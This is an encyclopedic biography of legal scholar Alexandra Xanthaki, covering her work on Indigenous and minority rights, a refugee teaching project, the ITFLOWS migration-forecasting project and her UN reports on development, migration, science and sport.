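# Alexandra Xanthaki: legal scholar and UN Special Rapporteur on cultural rights

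## Education, academic posts and appointment to the United Nations

Alexandra Xanthaki is a Greek scholar of international law, a professor at Brunel University of London and, since October 2021, the United Nations Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to examine and report on one subject or country. Before her appointment, Xanthaki had worked for two decades on the rights of Indigenous peoples and minorities, and lawyers in that field knew her mainly for a 2007 book on Indigenous rights and UN standards. The UN post has brought her a wider audience and some public quarrels, on subjects including Olympic eligibility and artificial intelligence.

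She took her first law degree at the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens in 1994. She then took a master's at Queen's University Belfast in human rights and emergency law, which covers the powers States assume in wars and other crises and the rights they may suspend. She moved to Keele University for a doctorate on Indigenous rights in the UN system. Her 2001 thesis is subtitled "self-determination, culture, land", words she kept for the book. She also qualified as a lawyer at the Athens Bar, according to Brunel University London's *Professor Alexandra Xanthaki*.

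Xanthaki got her first lectureship in 2000, at Keele. She moved to Liverpool in 2001 and to Brunel, in west London, in 2004. Soon after arriving at Brunel, she started the law school's first module on international human rights, which hundreds of students have since taken, according to Brunel University London's *From the UN to Brunel*. She was deputy head of the school from 2008 to 2011 and later its director of research, the post she held when the UN appointed her.

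In these years she also taught civil servants and Indigenous leaders in Vietnam, Pretoria, Kyiv and London. She worked with the International Labour Organization and the UN's own experts on Indigenous peoples, so she knew the UN's human rights system before she joined it. With the NGO Minority Rights Group International, she worked on behalf of the Latin American community at Seven Sisters in north London, whose area faced redevelopment, and gave an expert witness statement at the compulsory purchase hearing.

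### The refugee project in Greece

Xanthaki set up her best-known teaching project, called both the Athens Refugee Project and the Brunel Refugee Project, during the refugee crisis of 2015. She and a colleague, Ermioni Xanthopoulou, take small groups of Brunel law students to Greece, where the students volunteer at sites for migrants and refugees and ask state officials, NGOs and intergovernmental organisations how the system works. Her partners have included Maria Voutsinou of the Greek Ombudsman's office and Kenneth Hansen of Faros, an NGO for unaccompanied minors. Brunel's development and alumni office funds the trips.

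Sources differ slightly on when the project began. According to Brunel University London, she has led it since October 2015, but the biographical note to an article by Xanthaki (2022) gives early 2016 as the start of the students' volunteering. Most likely she launched the project in the autumn and the first students began volunteering some months later.

The project stopped during the pandemic and has since resumed, with a group in Greece in 2024. It also led to a Brunel module taught with staff of the Ombudsman's office and a part in ITFLOWS, an EU-funded project of 13 partners on technology and migration. In a promotional account, Brunel University London calls the scheme a first for a European university. It reports more about the students, who "come back transformed", than about the refugees they went to help.

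### Cultural rights and Article 15

Cultural rights are human rights to take part in cultural life, to create, to enjoy the arts and heritage, and to share in science. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone the right to take part freely in the cultural life of the community, enjoy the arts and share in scientific advances. It also gives authors a right to protection of their moral and material interests in what they produce.

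Unlike the Declaration, the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is a treaty, and its Article 15 binds the States that ratify it. The first paragraph of Article 15 protects much the same things as article 27 of the Declaration: cultural life, the benefits of science, and authors' interests. States must also take steps to conserve, develop and spread science and culture, respect the freedom that research and creative work need, and encourage international contacts in both fields. These rights can conflict, since a strong right for authors can limit what others may copy or use.

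Neither text defines "cultural life". In 2009 the UN committee that monitors the Covenant interpreted it broadly, to include language, religion, food, clothing, sport and games as well as the arts. Xanthaki's reading is at least as broad. In a podcast interview, Global Campus of Human Rights' *Reimagining values* (2025), she equated culture with ways of life. She said cultural rights allow people to keep and develop their own culture, and also to bring it into the common life of the country and help shape that life. She called these rights "the Cinderella of human rights". She also criticised governments for treating artistic freedom as a branch of free speech, an approach she argued leaves out creativity and innovation. She gave Norway as an example, though she thought its report on the subject was otherwise excellent.

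As an example of a violation, Xanthaki described a woman in France who plays a sport and wears a headscarf, and whom competition rules force to choose between the two. If sport is part of cultural life, the rule excludes her from something Article 15 entitles her to. Xanthaki supposed that the French authorities meant to promote equality between the sexes, but objected that they had not asked the women concerned why they covered their hair. This is her argument about what the law requires, and European judges have been more lenient towards France. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a case she mentioned herself that concerned a different garment, the European Court of Human Rights upheld the national ban on covering the face in public.

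Xanthaki does not think that an appeal to culture settles a dispute. Drawing on the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Lovelace v. Canada*, she argues that any restriction of a right must be reasonable and proportionate and must leave the core of the right intact. Some practices fail this test outright. On a visit to Rapa Nui (Easter Island), she learned that local women had gone to court against an attempt to defend child sexual abuse as custom. She spoke approvingly of the case because the people with most at stake had made the decision.

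In her *Opening address* to a conference in Riga on the Council of Europe's convention against trafficking in cultural property, Xanthaki (2023) said she was concerned with people's rights to heritage, not with the objects for their own sake. Under this approach, a court considering the theft of a sacred object would look at how the loss affected the community's cultural life, and the community would have a say in reparations.

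### How the office works

The UN Human Rights Council created the post for three years on 26 March 2009, when it adopted resolution 10/23, *Independent expert in the field of cultural rights*. Cuba sponsored the resolution. The expert's mandate was to identify good practice, find obstacles to cultural rights, work with States to remove them and study how cultural rights relate to cultural diversity. The first holder was the Pakistani sociologist Farida Shaheed. The Council changed the post's title from Independent Expert to Special Rapporteur in 2012, which made little practical difference.

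The post belongs to a larger system, the "special procedures". The UN Human Rights Council had 60 such mandates in 2024, 46 of them on themes and 14 on single countries. It fills them all in the same way:

1. The UN secretariat publishes a call for applications at least three and a half months before the session at which the Council will make the appointment. Governments, NGOs and other bodies may nominate candidates, and so may individuals, on the list in CRIN's *UN Special Procedures at the Human Rights Council*. For the cultural rights post in 2021, IFACCA (2021), the international federation of arts councils, gave a deadline of noon on 11 June and asked for an online survey, a form and a motivation letter.
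2. Five ambassadors, the Consultative Group, review the candidates and shortlist three for each post, according to ISHR's *UN experts appointments should ensure independence expertise and diversity*. (ISHR, the International Service for Human Rights, is an NGO that follows these appointments closely.) Under the rules of the UN Human Rights Council, a member whom anyone has lobbied about a candidate must tell the others.
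3. The President of the Council consults the regional and political groups of States and proposes one name per post. The UN Human Rights Council's *Letter from the HRC President with the list of candidates* (2026) is a recent example.
4. The Council makes the appointments at the end of the session.

Competition can be stiff. Early in 2026, 341 people applied for 17 vacancies and 41 reached the shortlists, according to GQUAL Campaign's *Inside the 61st Session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). States influence the choice, especially at the second and third steps. After appointment, holders' independence is protected because they serve in a personal capacity, do not represent their country, and are neither UN staff nor paid. Nolan, Leibl and colleagues point out in *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures* (2025) that most holders therefore need another job and cannot give the mandate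 all their time. Xanthaki has remained a professor throughout her mandate.

One of her three main tools is the thematic report, a study of a single issue. According to Brunel University London, she writes two a year, one for the Human Rights Council and one for the UN General Assembly. Each starts with research and consultation. For the report due in October 2026, on how to assess what States do to implement cultural rights, she accepted written contributions from 15 April to 22 May through the UN Human Rights Office's *Call for inputs on assessing the implementation of cultural rights* (2026). The office posts submissions online unless the sender asks it not to. States and NGOs can question her when she presents a report in Geneva, but only States can do so at the General Assembly.

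She also visits countries, normally two a year, and needs the government's invitation for an official visit. At the end of 2021, 128 of the 193 UN member States had issued a standing invitation to all thematic experts, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Facts and figures with regard to the special procedures in 2021* (2022). She issues a statement of preliminary findings when she leaves and later sends the Council a full report. In Chile in 2024, Xanthaki met ministry officials, members of Congress, artists, academics and Indigenous leaders. Her main request, according to Scoop's *UN Expert Urges Chile To Prioritise Cultural Rights*, was for an overall plan for cultural rights instead of piecemeal measures. The full report was due in March 2025.

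Finally, when someone sends her a credible complaint, she can write to the government concerned, or in some cases to a company, to set out the alleged violation and ask for an explanation or for action. The UN Human Rights Office sends letters for governments to the country's mission in Geneva, which passes them to the relevant ministry. Experts often write jointly when a case falls under several mandates. The letters and any replies later go into a public database.

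None of this is binding. A Special Rapporteur cannot fine a State, annul a law or order a company to stop, and a government may leave a letter unanswered. Nolan and colleagues argue that expertise, visibility and public pressure still change behaviour. Their examples include Rozina Islam, a Bangladeshi journalist who faced charges under the Official Secrets Act from 2021. Several UN experts took up her case in 2023 and 2024, and a court acquitted her in August 2024. But the government that had prosecuted her fell that month, so it is hard to tell how much the experts' letters contributed. Most claims about the influence of Special Rapporteurs face this difficulty, including claims about Xanthaki's work.

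### Appointment in 2021 and length of term

The Council appointed Xanthaki at its 48th session, which ran from 13 September to 11 October 2021. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Forty-eighth Regular Session after Adopting 25 Resolutions* (2021) lists her among three experts appointed to fill vacancies. Her university announced that she had been "elected", but this is imprecise because the Council fills special procedures posts by appointment. The secret ballot it held at that session was for a seat on its Advisory Committee. She attended the induction for new experts in Geneva that November.

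She succeeded Karima Bennoune, then of the University of California, Davis, who had served the maximum of six years. Brunel University London already had a Special Rapporteur in its law school, Javaid Rehman, who had covered Iran since 2018. In *Professor named UN Special Rapporteur in rare double for Brunel*, the university said it believed no other UK university had two at once.

The mandate on cultural rights lapses unless the UN Human Rights Council renews it every three years. The Council renewed it in March 2021, some months before Xanthaki's appointment, and again in spring 2024 by resolution 55/5. Council rules separately limit a thematic expert to two three-year terms. Xanthaki's first term ended in October 2024, and she has continued into a second. She reported to the Council in 2025 under resolution 55/5, and the UN Human Rights Office still named her as the mandate holder in May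 2026. The six-year limit on her service falls in October 2027.

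## Scholarship on Indigenous peoples, minorities and migrants

Xanthaki's *Indigenous Rights and United Nations Standards* came out in May 2007, four months before the UN General Assembly adopted its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Her chapter on the draft declaration was soon out of date, but the book's main question has stayed more relevant. She asked how far international law could already meet the demands Indigenous peoples were making at the UN, and what would have to change to meet the rest.

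In 2007 the binding law specific to Indigenous peoples consisted mostly of two International Labour Organization treaties. The first, Convention 107 of 1957, aimed to assimilate Indigenous peoples. Xanthaki objected that its exceptions in the interest of the State undid many of its better provisions. Convention 169 of 1989 dropped assimilation, called Indigenous populations "peoples", protected their cultures and lands, and gave them a part in decisions that affect them. Xanthaki thought it struck a better balance between individual and collective rights, according to Marcus Goffe's review of the book (2010).

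### Self-determination, culture and land

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its political status and its economic, social and cultural development. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that all peoples had this right, but it had colonies in mind, and lawyers understood the right to apply to territories geographically separate from the State that ruled them. Later declarations extended the right to peoples under racist regimes (1970) and to peoples in independent States (1975). Most Indigenous peoples live inside existing States, whose governments feared that recognising their self-determination would allow them to secede.

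Xanthaki rejected the common approach of tying self-determination to colonial rule, which she thought counter-productive for Indigenous peoples because decolonisation was more or less complete. She also rejected another common approach, stretching the right to cover sovereignty, culture, religion and the economy all at once, as "a poor legislative method" that could distort the right's meaning. She proposed dividing the claims among three rights. Self-determination would cover political power. Cultural claims would rest on cultural rights, which States had already accepted in several treaties. Economic claims, including much of the claim to land, would rest on the right to development, which the General Assembly had proclaimed in 1986. She left secession open as a last resort for peoples whom a government shuts out, to be judged case by case.

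The plan depends on cultural rights being strong enough to support the claims she assigned to them, and her own chapter on culture gives reasons to doubt that they are. Non-Indigenous lawyers, she wrote, tend to think of culture as creative work that somebody owns, while Indigenous peoples usually mean a whole way of life. International law also tends to protect culture for the benefit of States rather than groups. Goffe argued that if the law on culture is so inadequate, that is a reason to include control over culture in a special Indigenous right to self-determination. This is the most damaging point in his review because it uses her own evidence against her. He also faulted her for leaving out the World Intellectual Property Organization's long negotiations on traditional knowledge.

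Xanthaki also examined Indigenous land rights, including *terra nullius*, the doctrine by which colonisers treated inhabited land as belonging to nobody, and the difficulties of fitting Indigenous ownership into Australia's land registration system. She discussed compromises that let a community use land and share in its management without owning it. Mauro Barelli (2008), in a review for the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, doubted that the right to development could support land claims, because it appeared only in non-binding texts and lawyers still disagreed about what it contained and who held it. Goffe wanted her to propose a legal standard that would protect Indigenous land adequately.

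Her land chapter also traces the development of a right to be consulted. A government that only has to consult can go ahead even if the community objects. Free, prior and informed consent is a stronger standard, which requires the community to agree, without pressure and with full information, before a measure affects it. The 2007 Declaration applies this standard unevenly. Article 10 prohibits States from relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent. Article 32, which covers mines, dams and similar projects, requires States to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers still disagree about whether a refusal stops the project.

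### How reviewers and the Declaration treated the book

Siegfried Wiessner (2009) reviewed the book for the *American Journal of International Law*. In the *Modern Law Review*, Stephen Allen thought it was strongest on self-determination and praised the pragmatic way Xanthaki had assembled scattered standards into a coherent account. Goffe agreed about self-determination but thought the chapters on culture and land had too little analysis.

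The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four later endorsed it. Article 3 recognises Indigenous self-determination in the same words that the 1966 human rights Covenants use for all peoples, including the words on economic, social and cultural development. The right as written is therefore wider than the one Xanthaki had recommended. The outcome on secession was closer to her expectations. She had written that if States refused the draft's provisions, the only realistic alternative was to recognise self-determination with a proviso against secession. States accepted the right, but article 4 directs it towards self-government in internal affairs and another clause protects the territory of existing States. Barelli noted that the United Kingdom went further in limiting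 the right, telling the Assembly that article 3 created a new right, separate from the one other peoples have.

In *Indigenous Self-Determination* (2019), Xanthaki replied to the scholar Joseph Massad, who had argued that States came to support self-determination only once it no longer meant independence. She largely accepted his account of the history ("States are not suicidal") but denied that it settled the question for Indigenous peoples. Indigenous leaders had said at the UN for decades that they wanted control over their lives and a fair place in the State, and the Declaration gave them a right that matched those claims. She thought secession remained possible in theory where a government excludes part of the population and commits gross and continuous abuses, and every other means has failed.

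She was less confident about what had happened since. The negotiators of 2007 had left a disagreement unresolved. Indigenous peoples in North America insisted on sovereignty, while many in Asia, Africa and Latin America would have settled for strong human rights. Slow progress had revived the disagreement, and some Indigenous people in Canada now saw official self-government as colonial rule under another name. Xanthaki quoted Claire Charters's review of Xanthaki's book, which said that fitting Indigenous claims into current international law is like putting "a square peg in a round hole". She somewhat favoured Andrew Erueti's proposal to base the right on both decolonisation and human rights. This was a change of emphasis, because in 2007 she had thought the colonial argument unhelpful.

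She also edited three collections in these years. *Minorities, Peoples and Self-Determination* (2004), edited with Nazila Ghanea, honours the minority rights lawyer Patrick Thornberry, and her own chapter covers the meaning and scope of self-determination. She edited *Reflections on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2011) with her former reviewer Stephen Allen, and wrote in it about what collective rights would mean for Indigenous women. Her chapter in *Indigenous Peoples' Cultural Heritage* (2017) describes how heritage law is scattered across many instruments. In a separate chapter on the European Union, Xanthaki argued that minorities there have some protection for intangible heritage, but that the State largely controls their tangible heritage.

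### Cultural rights and women's rights

Much of Xanthaki's work on minorities starts from the claim that no State is culturally neutral. In *Multiculturalism and International Law* (2010), she argued that a State which ignores cultural differences in effect backs the majority, whose language, holidays and habits already shape its institutions, and that special rights for minorities correct this imbalance. She pointed out that the Permanent Court of International Justice had accepted the principle as early as 1935, when it held in its advisory opinion on minority schools in Albania that equality in fact may require different treatment. But she did not want groups to live apart, and preferred what the legal scholar Adeno Addis calls critical pluralism, in which minorities are partners who help to change the national identity.

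Xanthaki gave her fullest answer to the question of what to do when a minority's practice harms some of its own members in *When Universalism becomes a Bully* (2019). The paper responded to a report by Karima Bennoune, whom she succeeded as Special Rapporteur two years later. Bennoune had defended the universality of human rights against those who use culture to excuse abuses. Xanthaki agreed that human rights bind everyone, but worried that States also use universality as an excuse. During the drafting of the 2007 Declaration, several governments had objected to collective rights as such, and some raised women's rights as a concern. She also saw a double standard in public debate, where people blame "culture" when a migrant woman suffers violence, but few of them blamed Western culture in response to the #MeToo campaign.

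Xanthaki argued that some practices must stop even if the women of the group accept them. These are practices that violate a right that allows no exception, such as the right to life or freedom from torture and slavery, or that destroy the core of any other right. She included forced marriage and acid attacks among them. For all other practices she relied on subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest competent group should decide unless there is good reason to go higher. She argued that this principle gives Indigenous women the first decision on practices that affect them, ahead of the State, the UN and the male leaders of the community, and that outsiders should respect the result even if it disappoints other feminists.

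Xanthaki argued that the woman's choice must be real. She adopted a test from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, which requires acceptable alternatives, reasonable freedom from coercion and deception, and an upbringing that has enabled the woman to reflect on her situation. A formal right to leave the group is not enough, because a woman without schooling or money may have nowhere to go, and because leaving means the victim gives up her community while the practice continues. Xanthaki therefore held the State responsible for improving education, health care and safety, in ways that respect the culture, so that women can challenge harmful customs themselves.

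The strongest objection concerns consent given under bad conditions. In *Cultural Harm and Engaging the Limits of a Right to Cultural Identity*, Andrew Fagan uses domestic abuse to argue that a practice is not justified merely because nobody openly opposes it. Xanthaki requires more than a lack of opposition, so the objection does not defeat her outright. But she also reports that many Indigenous women lack education and health care and face violence at home. By Friedman's test, many of them cannot yet choose freely, so the procedure is weakest where women need it most. Somebody has to judge whether they are free enough for their decision to count. This will often be a court or a UN committee, which subsidiarity was supposed to keep out of the first decision.

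Much also depends on how one defines the core of a right, and Xanthaki's view of this seems to have changed. In 2010 she thought that an adult who had freely chosen a headscarf must be able to wear it, but that the burqa violated the core of women's rights and should not be allowed, even if freely chosen. In 2019 she criticised the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *S.A.S. v. France* for overriding the choice of a woman "no matter how educated, articulate and free she is". Yet the face-covering ban in that case is close to what she had recommended in 2010. Her later position fits better with her general view that the women concerned should decide.

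### Integration and the rights of forced migrants

In a 2010 article, Xanthaki still used "integration" approvingly, to mean the result of including minorities as equals. She later turned against the word. Her conference paper *Minority integration rhetoric* describes it as a buzz-word that had spread from debates about immigrants to policy on minorities in general, and as an obstacle to their empowerment. In 2016 she published an article titled *Against Integration, for human rights*. She had already objected in the 2010 article to asking newcomers to accept the dominant "way of life", because it shuts them out of shaping the society they have joined.

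After 2015, when she began taking students to Greece, she applied this thinking to refugees. In *Forced migrants in Europe and their cultural rights* (2023), Xanthaki argued that forced migrants are entitled to the protection international law gives members of minorities, and that policymakers had completely neglected this. Refugee law is mainly about safety and status. Minority law would add the right to maintain, together with others, one's culture, religion and language, and to have a say in decisions. It can also require the State to act, since the UN Human Rights Committee has held that tolerance and non-discrimination alone do not satisfy article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty provision on minorities.

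The legal case is fairly strong. *'Old' and 'New' Minorities, Citizens and Non-Citizens*, a guide from the UN staff college (UNSSC), explains that the Human Rights Committee applies article 27 to everyone within a State's jurisdiction, including migrant workers and even visitors. Her claim of complete neglect needs some qualification, at least for the wider debate. Stephanie Berry, who took her doctorate at Brunel, had already proposed a similar approach in *Mainstreaming a minority rights-based approach to refugee and migrant communities in Europe*, written for Minority Rights Group. The harder obstacle is political, because many European governments reserve minority status for citizens or long-settled groups.

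### ITFLOWS and the prediction of migration

Xanthaki led Brunel University London's part in ITFLOWS, a project that ran from 2020 to 2023 and built software called the EUMigraTool. The tool was meant to help aid groups and local authorities prepare shelter and support by estimating how many people were coming. Her team's job was to assess and monitor how it might affect human rights, although the university's statement that she "joined forces with Computer Scientists" to predict migration with AI makes it sound as if she helped build it. Tschalaer, Xanthaki and Xanthopoulou drew on the team's work for their 2025 *Human Rights Quarterly* article, *Human Rights Risks of Migration Flow Predictions and Policy Implications Within the EU*.

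The tool has two parts. The small-scale model simulates people fleeing a conflict into neighbouring countries. It uses Flee, a program developed by computer scientists at Brunel, which creates imaginary individuals with an age, gender and language and moves them according to rules that humans wrote. A user can close a border or move a camp in the simulation and see where people would go and when they would arrive. The model needs no personal data, and its designers do not count it as AI because it does not learn by itself. The large-scale model, which does learn, uses the EU's asylum statistics, topics from the national press and Google search trends to produce monthly forecasts of asylum applications.

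The first risk that Tschalaer and colleagues identified was bad data. The UN refugee agency and the EU's statistics office define migrants and refugees differently, and sudden events such as the war in Ukraine disrupt forecasts based on past data. Asylum statistics rarely record how many claims succeed or fail on grounds of gender-based persecution. A forecast may therefore miss women, children and LGBTQI+ people, and reception centres that rely on it may be unprepared for them. Tschalaer and colleagues thought such bias was harder to find in a self-learning model than in one with written rules, and recommended models with written rules where possible. This advice is sensible, though it also favours the kind of model that Brunel had contributed.

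An accurate forecast could also do harm. A border force that knows where people will arrive can send boats to rescue them or guards to push them back. Victims might struggle to hold anyone responsible, because different organisations design and use the software, and the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights may not apply if a forecast contains no personal data. Claims against the EU itself are hard to win. In 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed refugees' claim for damages against Frontex, the EU border agency, on a strict reading of what counts as causing harm.

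Tschalaer and colleagues therefore wanted to withhold predictions from States and Frontex and, where possible, to restrict the tools to civil society. An independent committee would decide who could use a tool and for how long, and use would stop if serious risks remained. But in September 2022, while the project was still running, a civil society statement published as Statewatch's *Using AI tools to predict migration flows* argued that the risks of the EUMigraTool "cannot be mitigated" and that the project was helping to build the infrastructure for predicting migration, whatever its aims.

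The critics have a point about control. Tschalaer and colleagues mention that the simulation's source code is public, so a committee that refuses Frontex access to the tool cannot stop it from running the code. They also suggest a standard software licence that shifts liability for misuse from developers to users, which protects the project's partners better than it protects migrants. EU law has not provided the missing control either. They were writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act that classed migration forecasting as high-risk, but the Act adopted in 2024 left forecasting off that list.

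## UN reports and disputes over sport, 2022 to 2024

Xanthaki wrote six thematic reports between 2022 and 2024, three for the Human Rights Council and three for the General Assembly. She presented the first in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and opened by speaking about the war (UN Geneva, 2022). The report, *Cultural rights* (2022), sets out a programme for her term in 14 pages. She started from substantive equality, which requires States to correct disadvantages in practice as well as in law. According to *49th Session of the Human Rights Council*, a summary by the Geneva NGO GICJ, she relied partly on the treaty article on minorities, as she had in her earlier scholarship. IFACCA (2022) lists historic sites and objects, living traditions and the natural environment among her planned subjects. *Libraries Upholding Cultural Rights*, by the international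 library federation IFLA, adds that she meant to work with other UN bodies on the problems of people who face several disadvantages at once.

### Development

Her first large subject was development. In 2015 UN member States adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals with 169 targets. Xanthaki (2022), in *Development and cultural rights*, found that only four targets mention culture: one on heritage, one on education and two on tourism. She thought this omission mattered legally. Self-determination, which the two 1966 Covenants protect, covers cultural as well as economic development, so a project that raises incomes but destroys a way of life violates part of what States have promised. Because the Goals are voluntary and the Covenants are binding, a government cannot use the Goals to excuse a violation.

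Xanthaki set out five principles. Development should include cultural development, reverse inequalities and stereotypes, follow the decisions of the communities concerned, avoid a single model for everyone and stay open to change. The third principle is the most demanding for governments, because she wanted communities to lead projects from conception to management, even if they chose something other than the economic model that States and lenders prefer. She did not think it enough for officials to design a project and then adapt it to local customs.

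Several of her cases concern conservation and clean energy, which most people regard as good causes. According to a submission she received, the Batwa of Uganda lost their ancestral forests when the government created a national park in 1991. They now perform their culture for tourists and receive none of the programme's money, yet tourism that "promotes local culture" is one of the four targets. In Norway, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a wind farm on the Fosen peninsula violated the right of Sami reindeer herders to enjoy their culture. Xanthaki cited the judgment as a sign that courts will enforce cultural rights against energy projects. But the turbines kept running, so the herders did not get their pasture back.

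Xanthaki's claims about consent went further than the law clearly supports. She wrote in 2022 that the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples obliges States to obtain Indigenous peoples' consent before any project that affects them, although the wording of article 32 leaves this in dispute. In 2023 she extended the requirement to "Indigenous and local communities" and called international law "very clear" on the point. Non-Indigenous local communities have a well-established right to take part in decisions, but few lawyers would say they have a veto.

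She also left out her own connection with two of her success stories. The 2022 report describes the campaign to save the Latin American market at Seven Sisters, where the developer withdrew in 2021, as a rare victory, but does not mention that she had worked for that community. Her later report on migration praises Brunel's refugee project in Athens without mentioning that she leads it. Both are reasonable examples, but she should have told readers about her involvement.

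Her main recommendation was that governments and lenders assess a project's effect on cultural rights before it starts, and reject any assessment that ignores living heritage or excludes the people affected. She also supported a separate goal on culture in whatever replaces the current Goals after 2030.

The second report, Xanthaki (2023), in *Development and cultural rights*, examined the international organisations and concluded that they "are currently failing to respect cultural rights". She believed it was the first comprehensive study of the question. Her judgments varied a good deal from one organisation to another:

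| Organisation | What she credited | What she criticised |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Recent policies on gender and climate change | Denies that its policies have a link with human rights; lends without assessing the effect on them; has no complaints procedure |
| World Bank | Standards on heritage and Indigenous consent, in force since 2018; an independent complaints panel | Does not press States when cultural rights conflict with economic aims |
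| World Trade Organization | Narrow exceptions for national treasures and film quotas | Treats culture as goods and services |
| World Intellectual Property Organization | Gives Indigenous representatives a voice in talks on traditional knowledge | Takes too narrow a view of culture |
| UNESCO | Member States' 2022 declaration, which names cultural rights | Sometimes consults Indigenous peoples without seeking their consent |
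| UN refugee agency | A scheme that helps refugees sell their crafts | Has not made such work a general policy |

The evidence against the World Bank is good because much of it comes from the Bank's own complaints panel. In Chamoli, in northern India, the Bank accepted that a power line had damaged the heritage and cultural identity of residents who had not been informed or consulted. In a 2018 case in Jharkhand, the Bank admitted it had not applied its consent policy to the Santhal people, but it could no longer stop the construction.

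The case against the IMF is weaker on culture. Xanthaki argued that the Fund's loan conditions force governments to cut spending and that cultural institutions suffer first. But the study she cited for such cuts is about local councils in England, and Britain adopted its austerity programme after 2008 without an IMF loan. Her evidence on education was more relevant. In sub-Saharan Africa, privatisation that the Fund required raised school fees, and many girls dropped out. Her claim about culture may well be true, but it needs evidence from countries that borrowed from the Fund.

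There is also a legal gap, because saying that an organisation fails to respect a right suggests that it has a duty to do so, and the IMF denies having that duty. Xanthaki agreed with the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights that UN agencies must uphold human rights, but chose not to examine each organisation's obligations. She relied instead on the obligations of States. A government remains bound by its treaty obligations when it votes at the IMF or negotiates a trade agreement, so it should refuse measures that violate cultural rights. This argument holds whether or not the IMF itself has any duty. It also places some of the blame on governments, since the World Bank finances what they request and they rarely request cultural projects. She advised governments to start requesting them, and told the organisations to assess cultural rights before, during and after each project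 and to interrupt any project that lacks the required consent.

In 2023 she criticised Chile, among other countries, because its progress report on the Goals mentioned cultural diversity but did not connect it with cultural rights. On her 2024 visit, she asked for an overall plan to fill a similar gap in domestic policy. Her full report, *Visit to Chile*, went to the Council in 2025.

### Migration and science

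Between the two development reports, Xanthaki (2023), in *Cultural rights and migration*, applied her earlier argument about migrants and minority rights to all of the world's estimated 280 million migrants, including those without papers. She argued that migrants have a right both to keep their own culture and to take part in the culture of the country they live in. In her view, States that offer only the second, usually through lessons in language and national history, are practising a mild form of assimilation. She also asked what these States were teaching the rest of the population about migrants.

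Xanthaki reported that some arts councils fund only citizens. Migrant artists told her that people expect them to make work about their suffering and regard them as ungrateful if they criticise the host country. She recommended that States abolish restrictions based on an artist's legal status and create shared public spaces, such as libraries, where migrants and locals can meet. She also supported a "heritage title", under which people who had to leave cultural objects behind would keep a claim to them even if someone else now owns them. The UN's migration agency later published an abridged extract from the report in *Migration and Diversity*, part of its teaching materials.

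Xanthaki wrongly cited article 1(2) of the convention against racial discrimination as ruling out distinctions between citizens and non-citizens. The article says that the convention does not apply to such distinctions. However, the committee that monitors the treaty has interpreted this exception narrowly, and her conclusion has support in other treaties.

In *Right to participate in science*, her March 2024 report to the Council, Xanthaki (2024) argued that people have a right to take part in producing science and deciding its direction. Lawyers had usually understood the right to science as a right to its benefits, such as medicines. She relied on a 2020 interpretation of Article 15 by the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights, which treats science as part of cultural life. Her best example is the community advisory board in medical research. People with HIV or tuberculosis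 sit on these boards and can propose studies, question procedures and object when researchers leave out a group of patients. They do not replace the scientists, and Xanthaki said that not everyone's view on a scientific question deserves the same attention. She called for more channels between science and policy and for special measures to help excluded groups take part.

She was less clear about what counts as science. The UN committee requires critical inquiry and claims that others can test. Xanthaki wanted States to apply these criteria openly, so that Indigenous knowledge qualifies if it "broadly" meets them. She would let each Indigenous people choose whether to call its knowledge science. That choice determines what the knowledge is called, but a health ministry comparing two treatments still has to know whether they work. The published text also contained an error. Its advice to States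 was not to exclude reliable knowledge "anchored within predominant narratives", the opposite of what Xanthaki meant. In June she corrected this to knowledge that "sits outside" them.

### The right to take part in sport

UN human rights treaties protect a right to sport for particular groups, such as women and people with disabilities, but none gives it to everyone. In *The right to participate in sports*, Xanthaki (2024) based a general right on Article 15 and the UN committee's broad reading of it in 2009. She divided the right into three parts: access to facilities and events, participation in sport and its organisations, and contribution to decisions about how sport develops.

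Xanthaki argued that everyone has a right to compete for a place in an Olympic final under fair criteria, even if nobody has a right to the place itself. She considered selection by performance legitimate if the criteria are objective, evidence-based and regularly reviewed, and if people have had a real chance to reach the standard. A rule that excludes people must pursue a legitimate aim by the least restrictive means, and the body that made the rule should have to justify it if challenged.

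Sports federations are mostly private and have long defended the "autonomy of sport", the idea that governments should let them run their own affairs. Xanthaki argued that States must still prevent federations from violating rights, including abuses abroad by federations based on their territory. This matters especially for Switzerland, where many federations have their headquarters. She recommended that governments monitor sports bodies and penalise violations where appropriate, and that federations recognise professional athletes as workers.

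Much of the report is about ordinary participation. She had heard that some local councils kept football pitches locked so that refugee children would not spoil the grass. The Taliban had banned women from all sport in Afghanistan. She called on States to take positive action against discrimination when she presented the report in October 2024 (UN Geneva, 2024). The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights has since cited her view that the right covers sport at every level. Ashwini K.P., the UN expert on racism, also reported on sport in 2026 and asked States to collect data on racism in it (UN News, 2026).

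### Russian and Belarusian athletes

Four days after the invasion of Ukraine began, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) recommended that federations exclude athletes from Russia and Belarus. In September 2022 Xanthaki and the UN expert on racism wrote to the IOC and urged it to admit these athletes as neutrals under certain conditions, while still excluding the two countries' officials, flags and symbols. Xanthaki argued that peace was a legitimate aim, but that athletes are not responsible for what a State does and that exclusion should depend on individual conduct. In March 2023 she extended this argument to soldiers, saying that service in the Russian army should not disqualify an athlete but involvement in war crimes should.

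Ukraine's government and many of its athletes were furious. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that any neutral flag for Russians would be stained with blood. Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba pointed out that members of the Russian army's sports club had won 45 of Russia's 71 medals at the Tokyo Olympics. It is difficult to separate athletes from the State if so many of the top ones belong to an army club and the State uses their victories as propaganda.

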